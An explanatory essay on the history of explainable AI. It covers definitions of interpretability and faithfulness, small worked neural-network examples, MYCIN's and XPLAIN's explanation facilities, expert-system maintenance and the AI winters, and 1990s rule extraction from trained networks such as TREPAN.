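# Why research on explaining AI fell behind the models it was meant to explain

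## What it means to explain a model, and three senses of falling behind

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds and tests explanations, meant for people, of why an AI model gave a particular output or how the model works in general. The name was in print by 2004, but it became common only from about 2016, when most of the funding also began to arrive. The aim is older, since some AI programs in the 1970s could already print the reasons for their conclusions, which people had written into them as rules. The neural networks that later displaced these programs contained no such rules. Their designers could build them, train them and measure how often they were right, but could not say in ordinary words how they arrived at an answer. Whether research on explanation has fallen behind the models, and in what sense, depends on what a model is and what counts as explaining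 one.

### Models, parameters and training

A model is a program that turns inputs into predictions or other outputs. In the programs of the 1970s, people wrote the rules for doing this. In machine learning, people choose only the model's general form, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, which are called parameters.

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, often called neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes each unit as multiplying its inputs by weights, adding up the results and a constant, and passing the total through a fixed function that works roughly as a threshold. The architecture sets how many units there are and how they connect, but not the weights, so it defines a family of networks, and training picks one of them. Training starts from some initial weights, measures the network's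 error on a set of examples, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the average error. Researchers then test the network on examples they had held back and accept it if it does well, so neither training nor testing selects for weights that a person could understand.

### Two small models

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three inputs: the average age of their accounts in years (*a*), the number of late payments (*m*), and the share of their credit limit in use (*d*, between 0 and 1). Training has produced this formula, with numbers invented for the purpose:

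score = 50 + 2*a* − 8*m* − 30*d*

An applicant with ten-year-old accounts, one late payment and half the credit limit in use scores 50 + 20 − 8 − 15 = 47. One more late payment lowers any applicant's score by 8 points, whatever else is in the file, so a reader can learn the effect of a late payment from the weight −8 alone. The American credit-scoring company FICO has trained models of nearly this form and cited their interpretability as a reason, according to Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

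Now suppose a task has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted score with a cut-off can do this. Such a model outputs 1 when the score *ux* + *vy* exceeds a cut-off *t*. When both inputs are 0, the score is 0 and must not exceed *t*, so *t* is at least 0. When only one input is 1, the score must exceed *t*, so *u* and *v* are both greater than *t*. Then *u* + *v* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative, so the model wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

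A network with two units in a middle layer solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 when *x* + *y* exceeds 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 1.5. The final unit outputs 1 when A − B exceeds 0.5.

| *x* | *y* | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network has six weights, five of them +1 and one −1, and nobody could work out its behaviour from any one of them. Turning *x* on raises the output if *y* is off and lowers it if *y* is on, so the effect of *x* has no fixed sign that a single weight could represent. A reader has to follow the units together, which takes a minute with six weights.

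A second network computes the same four answers differently. Its unit C outputs 1 when *x* − *y* exceeds 0.5, its unit D when *y* − *x* exceeds 0.5, and its final unit when C + D exceeds 0.5. Someone who watched only the inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart.

### What kind of explanation

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to read directly. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that somebody applies after training. It might be a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered most, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton points out that post hoc explanations are attractive because researchers can keep an opaque model and its accuracy and still have something to show the user. He adds that people also explain their own decisions post hoc, since how they decide may be quite different from how they justify the decision.

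Explaining one output also differs from explaining the whole model. "The output is 1 because *x* is on" is correct when *x* is on and *y* is off, but false as a general description of the network. Heat maps have this limitation, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) thought that most methods then available would at best give explanations that were "locally reliable but globally misleading".

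Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. The explanation "it checks whether at least one input is on, then rules out the case where both are" predicts every output of both networks above, but it is faithful only to the first. Its error about the second can't be detected from the outputs. Lipton describes a real case with a similar problem. Researchers trained one model to choose actions and another to put its strategy into words, using explanations from human players as the second model's training targets. Such explanations can be plausible without describing what the first model did. Lipton also saw a danger in rewarding explanations for satisfying people, and compared it to admissions offices that credit their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words mask racial or gender discrimination.

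### Three levels of transparency

Lipton wrote his paper because he thought the word "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, yet papers used it as if it were a technical term. He proposed three levels of understanding a model directly rather than post hoc.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the entire model in reasonable time, following every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction. *Decomposability* means that each part of the model (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks (those with many layers). Their training methods worked well, but researchers did not understand why.

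A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The small network above is easy to simulate, though its individual weights have no meaning. In a linear score with ten thousand inputs, a person can read each weight, but nobody could calculate the score in their head. Even a readable weight can change with the choice of other inputs. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks. The claim holds for the training procedure, but for the other properties it depends on the size of the model and how heavily engineers have processed its inputs.

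Researchers still use Lipton's three levels, though not always as he meant them. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both use algorithmic transparency to mean understanding how the model gets from input to output, whereas Lipton meant understanding how it learned. Stein and Raidl distinguish the two as "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity", and argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible. Training depends sensitively on the initial weights and the data, and each update affects the next, so even a designer with a full record of the process may not understand it.

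### How large the models became

MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, had about 450 rules, and its builders recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that experts could easily examine and criticise them. AlexNet, the image recognition network that won a well-known contest in 2012, had about 60 million parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters. A person who read one parameter a second without stopping would finish AlexNet in just under two years, GPT-3 in about 5,500 and Kimi K3 in nearly 89,000.

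These figures show that nobody will simulate a modern model by hand, but they show much less about how hard the model is to understand. Rules and weights are not comparable units, since one rule can be a complete medical statement, while one weight almost never means anything by itself. The total parameter count can also overstate the computation behind a single answer. Kimi K3 sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, so only 104 billion of its parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Lipton makes a similar point about decision trees, where the path to an answer may be short even in an enormous tree because it follows questions down only one branch.

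How the parts combine matters more than how many there are. A thousand weights that each add their own amount to a score are easier to understand than a few dozen whose effects all depend on one another, as the effects of *x* and *y* did. But a model with too many parts is still hard to understand, even if each part is written in plain language. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* observes that a person can't work out a decision in their head when it depends on a very large number of rules, even simple ones, and Lipton was willing to call an unwieldy rule list less transparent than a compact neural network.

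### Epistemic opacity

Anyone with the storage can download Kimi K3 and look at every number in it, so secrecy cannot be the whole difficulty. Philosophers of science had already met the problem in computer simulations of things such as weather and galaxies. Their term for it comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person cannot know them all, given the kind of being the person is. Humphreys argued that most large simulations are essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to check.

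Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. A scientist may well know every step in a run of the program if the run is divided into a few large steps. Nobody can know every step if it is divided into billions of single additions, but then it is doubtful that each addition matters. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better because it allows for degrees of opacity and treats the problem as a lack of understanding, which a complete list of the additions would not fix.

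Humphreys later came to think that networks posed a further problem. In a passage that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses, he and Ramón Alvarado wrote of representations with features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". If that is right, a person might follow every step and still have no words for what the steps were about. A good explanation may also be incomprehensible to the people who need it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) imagine a complete mathematical theory of cancer, as exact as anything in physics, and point out that ordinary doctors could not read it.

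Some philosophers reply that users do not need such understanding. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a scientist may trust an opaque method if it reliably gives true results. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes this view and reports two objections. The first is that software errors are not randomly distributed, so good results on a sample may be weak evidence about untested cases. The second is that people most need to see inside a system when they want to know how it fails. The second objection is especially strong for neural networks, because their users usually ask for an explanation after something has gone wrong.

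### The usual account, and three claims inside it

Histories of the field tend to say that early AI programs could explain themselves because people could read their rules, that research on explanation declined when neural networks arrived, and that it revived in the mid-2010s, when networks had begun to work very well. O'Reilly's *An Overview of Explainability*, a chapter from a handbook for practitioners, gives almost exactly this account and places the decline after the introduction of neural networks in the 1980s. Emmert-Streib and colleagues likewise write that explainable AI "re-emerged" with the return of neural networks, after a period when AI used human-readable symbols.

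The dates are loose. Frank Rosenblatt had a trainable network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, and what spread in the 1980s was a practical way to train networks of several layers. A larger difficulty is that the story runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Researchers did less work on explanation once neural networks had arrived.
2. Researchers kept working on it, but models grew faster than the methods for explaining them.
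3. Researchers produced methods in quantity, and the methods did not explain what their makers said they explained.

Each claim needs different evidence. Substantial work on explaining networks from the supposedly quiet years would count against the claim of neglect. The claim about growth requires examples of methods that worked on the networks of their day but failed or became impractical on larger ones. To test whether the methods explained anything, researchers have to compare an explanation with the model's actual computation rather than rely on users' approval.

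The remedies differ as well. More money and people would remedy neglect. They would help with growth only if they led to methods whose workload grows more slowly than the models do. If the methods are unfaithful, more work of the same kind produces more unfaithful explanations. For example, a method that examines only inputs and outputs must give the same explanation for both of the small networks, and if that explanation is meant to describe the mechanism, it is wrong about at least one of them.

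## MYCIN and the expert systems that answered "why"

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University began work on it in 1972. It was one of the first expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines these as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. The Stanford group worked with specialists in infectious disease to write MYCIN's knowledge as if-then rules. A doctor could respond to one of the program's questions by typing WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule behind the question.

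### Reasoning backwards from a goal

Under one of MYCIN's rules, if an organism is gram-negative (a reaction to a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, the experts' estimate of how strongly the premises support the conclusion when all of them are certain. If the three premises have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN multiplies the lowest by the rule's factor, so the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

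MYCIN chose which rules to try by working backwards. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter from a book on MYCIN, follows the start of a consultation. The program always began with the rule that if some organism requires treatment, it should list the drugs that may work against it and pick the best. To apply this rule, it had to know whether any organism required treatment, so it looked up the rules for deciding that. One of them applied to organisms associated with significant disease. Five further rules helped decide whether an organism was significant, and under one of these it probably was if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

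For laboratory results, MYCIN reversed the order, asking the doctor first and using its rules only if the doctor did not know the answer.

Someone adding a rule to MYCIN did not have to specify how it fitted with the others. For each fact it might need, MYCIN kept a list of the rules that could establish it. Once a new rule was on the right list, the program would try it whenever that fact was needed.

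### WHY and HOW

Explanation was easy to add because MYCIN asked the doctor a question only when a rule needed the answer. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe first wrote a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help find errors. The group then realised that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English. They wrote an English phrase with blanks to fill in for each building block of the rule language. There were only 60 of these blocks, so the program could assemble the English for any rule, including rules written later. By 1975 Randall Davis had turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

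*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN finds its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and Rule 037, which connects the question to that goal. It prints both in English, separating the premises it has already established from the one still open. The established premises are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

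The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up one goal. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it prints Rule 003, which connects the two. HOW goes in the opposite direction. When the doctor types HOW and the number of the premise about oxygen, MYCIN prints that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor finally uses HOW to ask about the stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question where the doctor entered the result.

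MYCIN answered both commands from its history tree, a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down to answer HOW.

These explanations were faithful because the same rule produced both the question and the explanation, so changing the rule also changed the explanation. But the explanation routines never read the code of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that selected and applied the rules. Programmers had built their knowledge of how the interpreter worked into the routines, so if someone had altered the interpreter, the explanations would still have described the old one.

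### Testing the advice, and asking doctors what they wanted

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each proposed a treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received served as a tenth proposal. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten proposals for each case. They saw the proposals in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one came from a computer.

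| Source of the treatment | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most raters approved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The study supports the more modest claim that MYCIN prescribed for meningitis about as well as a specialist. It did not test MYCIN's explanations, since the raters saw only prescriptions.

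Doctors said they cared a lot about explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 doctors, 85 who had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 others connected with the university. The doctors rated fifteen possible features of an advice program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, averaging 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

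That prediction goes beyond the evidence. The physicians were rating statements on a form, not deciding whether to use a program on a busy ward, and only 41 per cent of those approached outside the course replied. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so its history could not show whether the prediction was right.

### The reasons missing from the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, built a tutoring program named GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he traced the problem to what the people who wrote the rules had left out.

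His example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact was stored anywhere in the program, and MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without them. A student who typed WHY when MYCIN asked for the child's age could learn that age affects the choice of drug. Typing WHY again would only show the broader goal of choosing a treatment.

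Adding the missing reasons to MYCIN was difficult, partly because a chain of reasons has no natural end. The binding of the drug to bone has its own explanation, which soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied much earlier, with the discoloured teeth, because they already know why nobody wants black teeth. Where to stop therefore depends on what the reader knows and wants the explanation for, and MYCIN had no information about either. Doctors also had trouble supplying the reasons. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they plainly did not go through these steps in practice. They had no need to, since the intermediate steps are much the same from one patient to the next.

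The rules also didn't record why each of their parts was there. One rule applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition to spare the doctor a pointless question, but MYCIN printed it in the same form as medical evidence. The program tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so the only reason it asked one question before another was often a rule's number. The certainty factors combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment.

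Clancey considered rewriting the rules around the causes of disease but saw a problem with that too. Doctors can't observe many of the causal steps. They usually infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, whereas the program would have to infer the diagnosis from how the organism entered. In his view, experts find a diagnosis through shortcuts and use causal knowledge mostly to check it or to explain something odd, so one set of rules might not suit both quick diagnosis and teaching. He did write a demonstration program that connected MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis to a single account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Alcoholism, for instance, lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

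MYCIN's explanations were therefore faithful but inadequate. They matched the rules the program had used, but a student wanted to know things it had never used. Research on later models has mostly struggled with faithfulness, but MYCIN shows that a method could achieve it and still not give people the explanation they wanted.

### Recording the reasons while building the program

William Swartout met the same problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its useful one. The program's first explanations were translations of its code. For example, it reported setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75" (hypercalcemia is a high level of calcium in the blood). In informal trials in 1979, medical students and other trainees wanted to know, for instance, why the program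 was temporarily reducing a dose, and the code did not contain the answer. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared such programs to a recipe, which a cook can use to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

The programmer had known the reasons, of course, and lost them when he turned them into code. XPLAIN, Swartout's replacement, wrote the dosing program itself and kept a record of why it wrote each part. It drew on two stores of knowledge, both of which people supplied. One, the domain model, held facts about cause and effect:

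- low potassium, high calcium and more digitalis each raise the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker;
- raised automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

The other store held general methods, which Swartout called domain principles. One was, in effect, that if a condition and a higher dose of a drug can both cause the same danger, the program should check for the condition and reduce the dose if the patient has it.

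XPLAIN began with the goal of giving digitalis and divided it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. For that goal, it searched the domain model for conditions that fit the principle about shared dangers. It found two, low potassium and high calcium, and for each it wrote an instruction to check the patient's level and lower the dose if necessary. It stored both instructions in a tree under the toxicity goal, and kept the facts and the principle it had used to write them.

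A doctor who typed "why?" when the program requested the potassium level got an answer drawn from this record. The answer was that low potassium and digitalis both raise automaticity, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. When the program next requested the calcium level, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the analogy with potassium. The same principle could be used for other drugs if someone supplied the facts about them.

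XPLAIN reproduced large parts of one medical program, which is some way from showing that the method would work in general. Where a step needed a numerical weight, XPLAIN requested the number from the developer, so the number came without a reason. It also could not help users who misunderstood its questions, although this had happened in the 1979 trials. (One subject was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could mean stable but abnormal.)

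Swartout moved to the University of Southern California, where he, Robert Neches, Johanna Moore and others began extending the approach in the mid-1980s in the Explainable Expert Systems project. They gave the program writer definitions of its terms as well as facts and methods, and again kept a record of how it had derived each part of the program from them. Moore later added a component that planned the explanations and saved each plan. When a user did not understand an explanation, the system could use the plan to identify what the explanation was meant to convey and present it another way.

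All this depended on people who knew the reasons and could write them down, and Clancey's doctors often could not. Neural networks are harder to explain because nobody chooses the value of a particular weight for a reason.

### Rules that outgrew their maintainers

Swartout also expected his design to make programs easier to change, because people could revise the facts and methods separately. The need for this was becoming urgent in industry. From 1980 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment used an expert system named XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had written the first version, called R1. Digital's products kept changing, so the rules had to change too. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that the system had grown to 6,200 rules in seven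 years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still worked well enough, but it was becoming harder to modify.

Programmers could read all of these rules, but they could not easily see how a new rule would affect the rest, since its effect depended on which other rules could apply at the same moment. Some conditions were there only to make rules run in the right order. Clancey had found the same practice in MYCIN, where some rules served mainly to control when others ran, but MYCIN had about 450 rules and XCON had nearly fourteen times as many. MYCIN's builders had thought it an advantage that the author of a new rule could ignore its relations to the old ones, but at XCON's size those relations were the main difficulty.

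Digital responded by rewriting the system in a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), which required programmers to state what role each rule played. Clancey and Swartout had wanted the same kind of explicitness. XCON is evidence that a model can grow too large for people to understand even when people have written every part of it in readable form, a problem that neural networks later made much worse.

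### The collapse of the market and the AI winters

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) divides explanation systems into three generations. Clancey co-wrote this review for DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The first generation, in the 1970s and 1980s, put a program's own rules and goals into words, as MYCIN did. The second, from the 1980s into the 1990s, tried to make up for what such translations lacked by using more background knowledge and paying more attention to the user and the course of the conversation. Explainable Expert Systems was one such project. The third consists of recent attempts to explain machine learning, above all deep neural networks.

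The second generation lost its support before it had solved its problems. In the mid-1980s companies sold expert-system software and expensive computers designed to run LISP. Cheaper general-purpose machines caught up, and the market for the LISP computers collapsed in 1987. By then many customers had found that expert systems were expensive to build and, as at Digital, to keep up to date. The software companies shrank or closed, and DARPA cut its spending on the field at about the same time.

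Research on explanation was especially vulnerable to this because it had hardly any institutions of its own. Researchers had mostly studied explanation as one component of an expert system, with money meant for expert systems. As that money ran out, many of them moved to neighbouring subjects such as tutoring programs and text generation. But Swartout and Moore were still publishing on explanation in expert systems in 1993.

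Historians of AI usually count two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell across the field. The first came in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile report for the British Science Research Council in 1973 and DARPA cut funding in the United States. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands date from those same years. Health agencies provided much of the money for medical expert systems (the National Institutes of Health helped to pay for XPLAIN), and this probably protected the systems from the cuts.

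The second AI winter, which began in about 1987, hurt research on explanation. Expert systems lost their market mainly because they were expensive and people had expected too much of them. Neural networks were gaining supporters at the time, but they had not taken over the work of expert systems, so their rise did not cause the decline of research on explanation.

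## Attempts in the 1990s to turn trained neural networks into rules

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network's behavior using if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can read. Its history suggests that research on explanation continued after neural networks arrived. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) cites fourteen earlier works on the subject, the oldest from 1988.

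Researchers knew that neural networks lacked the expert systems' ability to explain themselves. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle wrote in a 1995 survey that networks would not realise their full potential without "an explanation capability". *The Truth is in There*, by Johansson, König and Niklasson, quotes the passage and adds that users had accepted expert systems only because these could explain themselves at least a little. Gerald Peterson had argued in 1993 that nobody would use networks in critical applications without being convinced they were reliable, and that this required understanding their "inner workings" (cited in Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, 2020).

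### Why a trained network has no rules to print

MYCIN could print the rule behind a question because somebody had written that rule. Training a neural network produces only weights, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* as "large assemblages of real-valued parameters". The network usually does not behave as if it followed a few rules, with each hidden unit (a unit in a middle layer) standing for one condition. Frosst and Hinton (2017) give two reasons in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. The first is that a hidden unit's effect depends on the other units in its layer, so its role is hard to state in isolation. The second is that a network can decide reliably by combining a very large number of weak regularities in its training data. Some of these regularities are real and others are accidents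 of the sample, and nothing in the network distinguishes them.

Some researchers made the task easier by starting from rules, though most networks are not built that way. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik built experts' rules about molecular biology into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted a revised set of rules whose accuracy was close to the network's.

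### Opening the network, or only querying it

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the methods by how much each one uses the network's internal structure. *Decompositional* methods look for rules that describe the network's individual units. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box, run it on many inputs, and look for rules that reproduce its outputs. *Eclectic* methods combine the two.

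A decompositional method derives a rule from a unit's weights and constant. For example, suppose a unit has three on-off inputs, each with weight 4, and a constant of −6. The unit fires (outputs 1) when the total is above zero. One active input gives 4 − 6 = −2 and two give 8 − 6 = 2, so the rule "at least 2 of 3" describes the unit completely. If training had produced weights of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.3, the rule would be the same, because any two of them add up to more than 6 and no single one does.

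How readable the extracted rules are depends heavily on the form they can take. If only plain conjunctions are allowed, a unit that fires when at least two of its three inputs are on needs three rules: first and second, first and third, and second and third. A unit that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on needs 184,756 rules, one for every way of choosing 10 inputs from 20. The larger unit is no harder to understand than the small one, but nobody could read its rules in that form. Craven and Shavlik had found in earlier work that methods limited to conjunctions typically produced rule sets far too complex to comprehend.

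Decompositional methods can distinguish between networks that give identical answers, such as the two small ones described earlier. In one, they translate unit A as "at least one", unit B as "both", and the output as "A and not B". In the other, they translate the hidden units as "*x* and not *y*" and "*y* and not *x*", and the output as "either". A pedagogical method would give the same rules for both networks.

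The drawback is the amount of computation required. Johansson and colleagues point out that a unit with *n* inputs, each with *k* possible values, has *kⁿ* combinations to consider. That is about a million for 20 on-off inputs and about 18 quintillion for 64. Many of these methods also required a special architecture or training procedure, or assumed that every hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off.

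Andrews, Diederich and Tickle judged extracted rules by four criteria: accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. Fidelity here is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. It is weaker than faithfulness because it compares only outputs.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, a pedagogical method, grows a decision tree, which is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final classification. Ordinary tree-learning programs use only the training data, so they run short of examples as the tree gets deeper. If four questions in a row each halved a set of 303 patients, about 19 would remain for choosing the fifth. TREPAN can generate as many extra cases as it needs because the network can classify any case immediately.

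1. TREPAN runs the network on all the training examples and replaces the true answers with the network's answers.
2. It starts with a tree of one node. From then on, it always expands the node where it can gain the most fidelity, which it finds by multiplying the share of cases that reach a node by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 40 per cent of cases reach, with 10 per cent disagreement, scores 0.04. A node that only 10 per cent reach, with 50 per cent disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.
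3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the node, TREPAN invents more. It draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeps to the answers already given on the path to the node, and has the network classify the result.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by building an m-of-n test such as "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold". It adds one condition at a time and either keeps the required number or raises it by one.
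5. It turns a new node into a leaf, with a final answer, once it is confident that at least 95 per cent of the cases arriving there get the same answer from the network. The whole tree stops growing at 15 questions.

In the third step, TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Part of the tree may then describe how the network behaves on cases it will never be given.

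### The results, and what fidelity measured

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease from 13 features, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) from 57 features, recognising protein-coding regions of DNA from 64 features, and identifying the party of members of the US Congress from 15 votes. They removed a sixteenth vote, on physicians' fees, to make the last task harder. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard program, to train decision trees directly on the data. All figures are for examples not used in training.

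| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

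TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also contained fewer questions, but m-of-n questions take longer to read, and the advantage disappears on three of the four tasks if every condition in them is counted. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a substitute for measuring comprehensibility, which they thought was hard to do. They did not test whether doctors or biologists could use the trees.

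On promoters, the tree matched the true answer more often (87.6 per cent) than it matched the network it was supposed to describe (85.7 per cent). In a more extreme later case, Johansson and colleagues trained networks to predict, four weeks ahead, whether an unusually large share of people would name a certain make of car first when asked about advertisements. They then extracted rules by genetic programming, a method that repeatedly varies candidate rules and keeps the best. For Hyundai, the networks were right in 74 per cent of the 50 test weeks and the extracted rule in 94 per cent. The rule must therefore have contradicted the networks in at least 10 of those weeks, which makes it a doubtful description of them.

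Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this conflict the "fidelity-accuracy dilemma" and argued that the field had confused using a network to find good rules with understanding the network itself. Fidelity should not matter for the first goal, and the rules' accuracy should not matter for the second, since a faithful account has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Why the approach did not keep up

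The networks in the TREPAN experiments had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and some may have had no hidden units, which would make them plain weighted scores. A network with 64 inputs and 40 hidden units has about 2,600 parameters. AlexNet, sixteen years later, had more than 20,000 times as many. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) did extend TREPAN to groups of networks and to networks that predicted exchange rates or controlled lifts.

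Three years later, the method's inventors, Craven and Shavlik (1999), argued in *Rule Extraction* that nearly a decade of active research had not made the impact it should have. According to Johansson and colleagues, Craven and Shavlik thought that most researchers had neglected generality and scalability. By scalability they meant how a method's running time and the comprehensibility of its rules change as networks, data sets and numbers of features grow. They recommended methods that let the user give up some fidelity for a shorter answer, and methods that the user can stop at any time and still get the best rules found so far.

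TREPAN needs only a network's answers, so it would work in the same way on a network with a billion weights. But Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that reproducing more complicated behaviour may require a very large tree. In that case, limiting the tree to 15 questions keeps it readable but makes it match the network less closely. The questions also become harder to interpret when the inputs are no longer measurements that mean something to a doctor, such as blood pressure, but the brightness of single pixels, which means almost nothing to anyone. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that this is a general problem with deep learning, which typically works on raw data such as pixels and characters.

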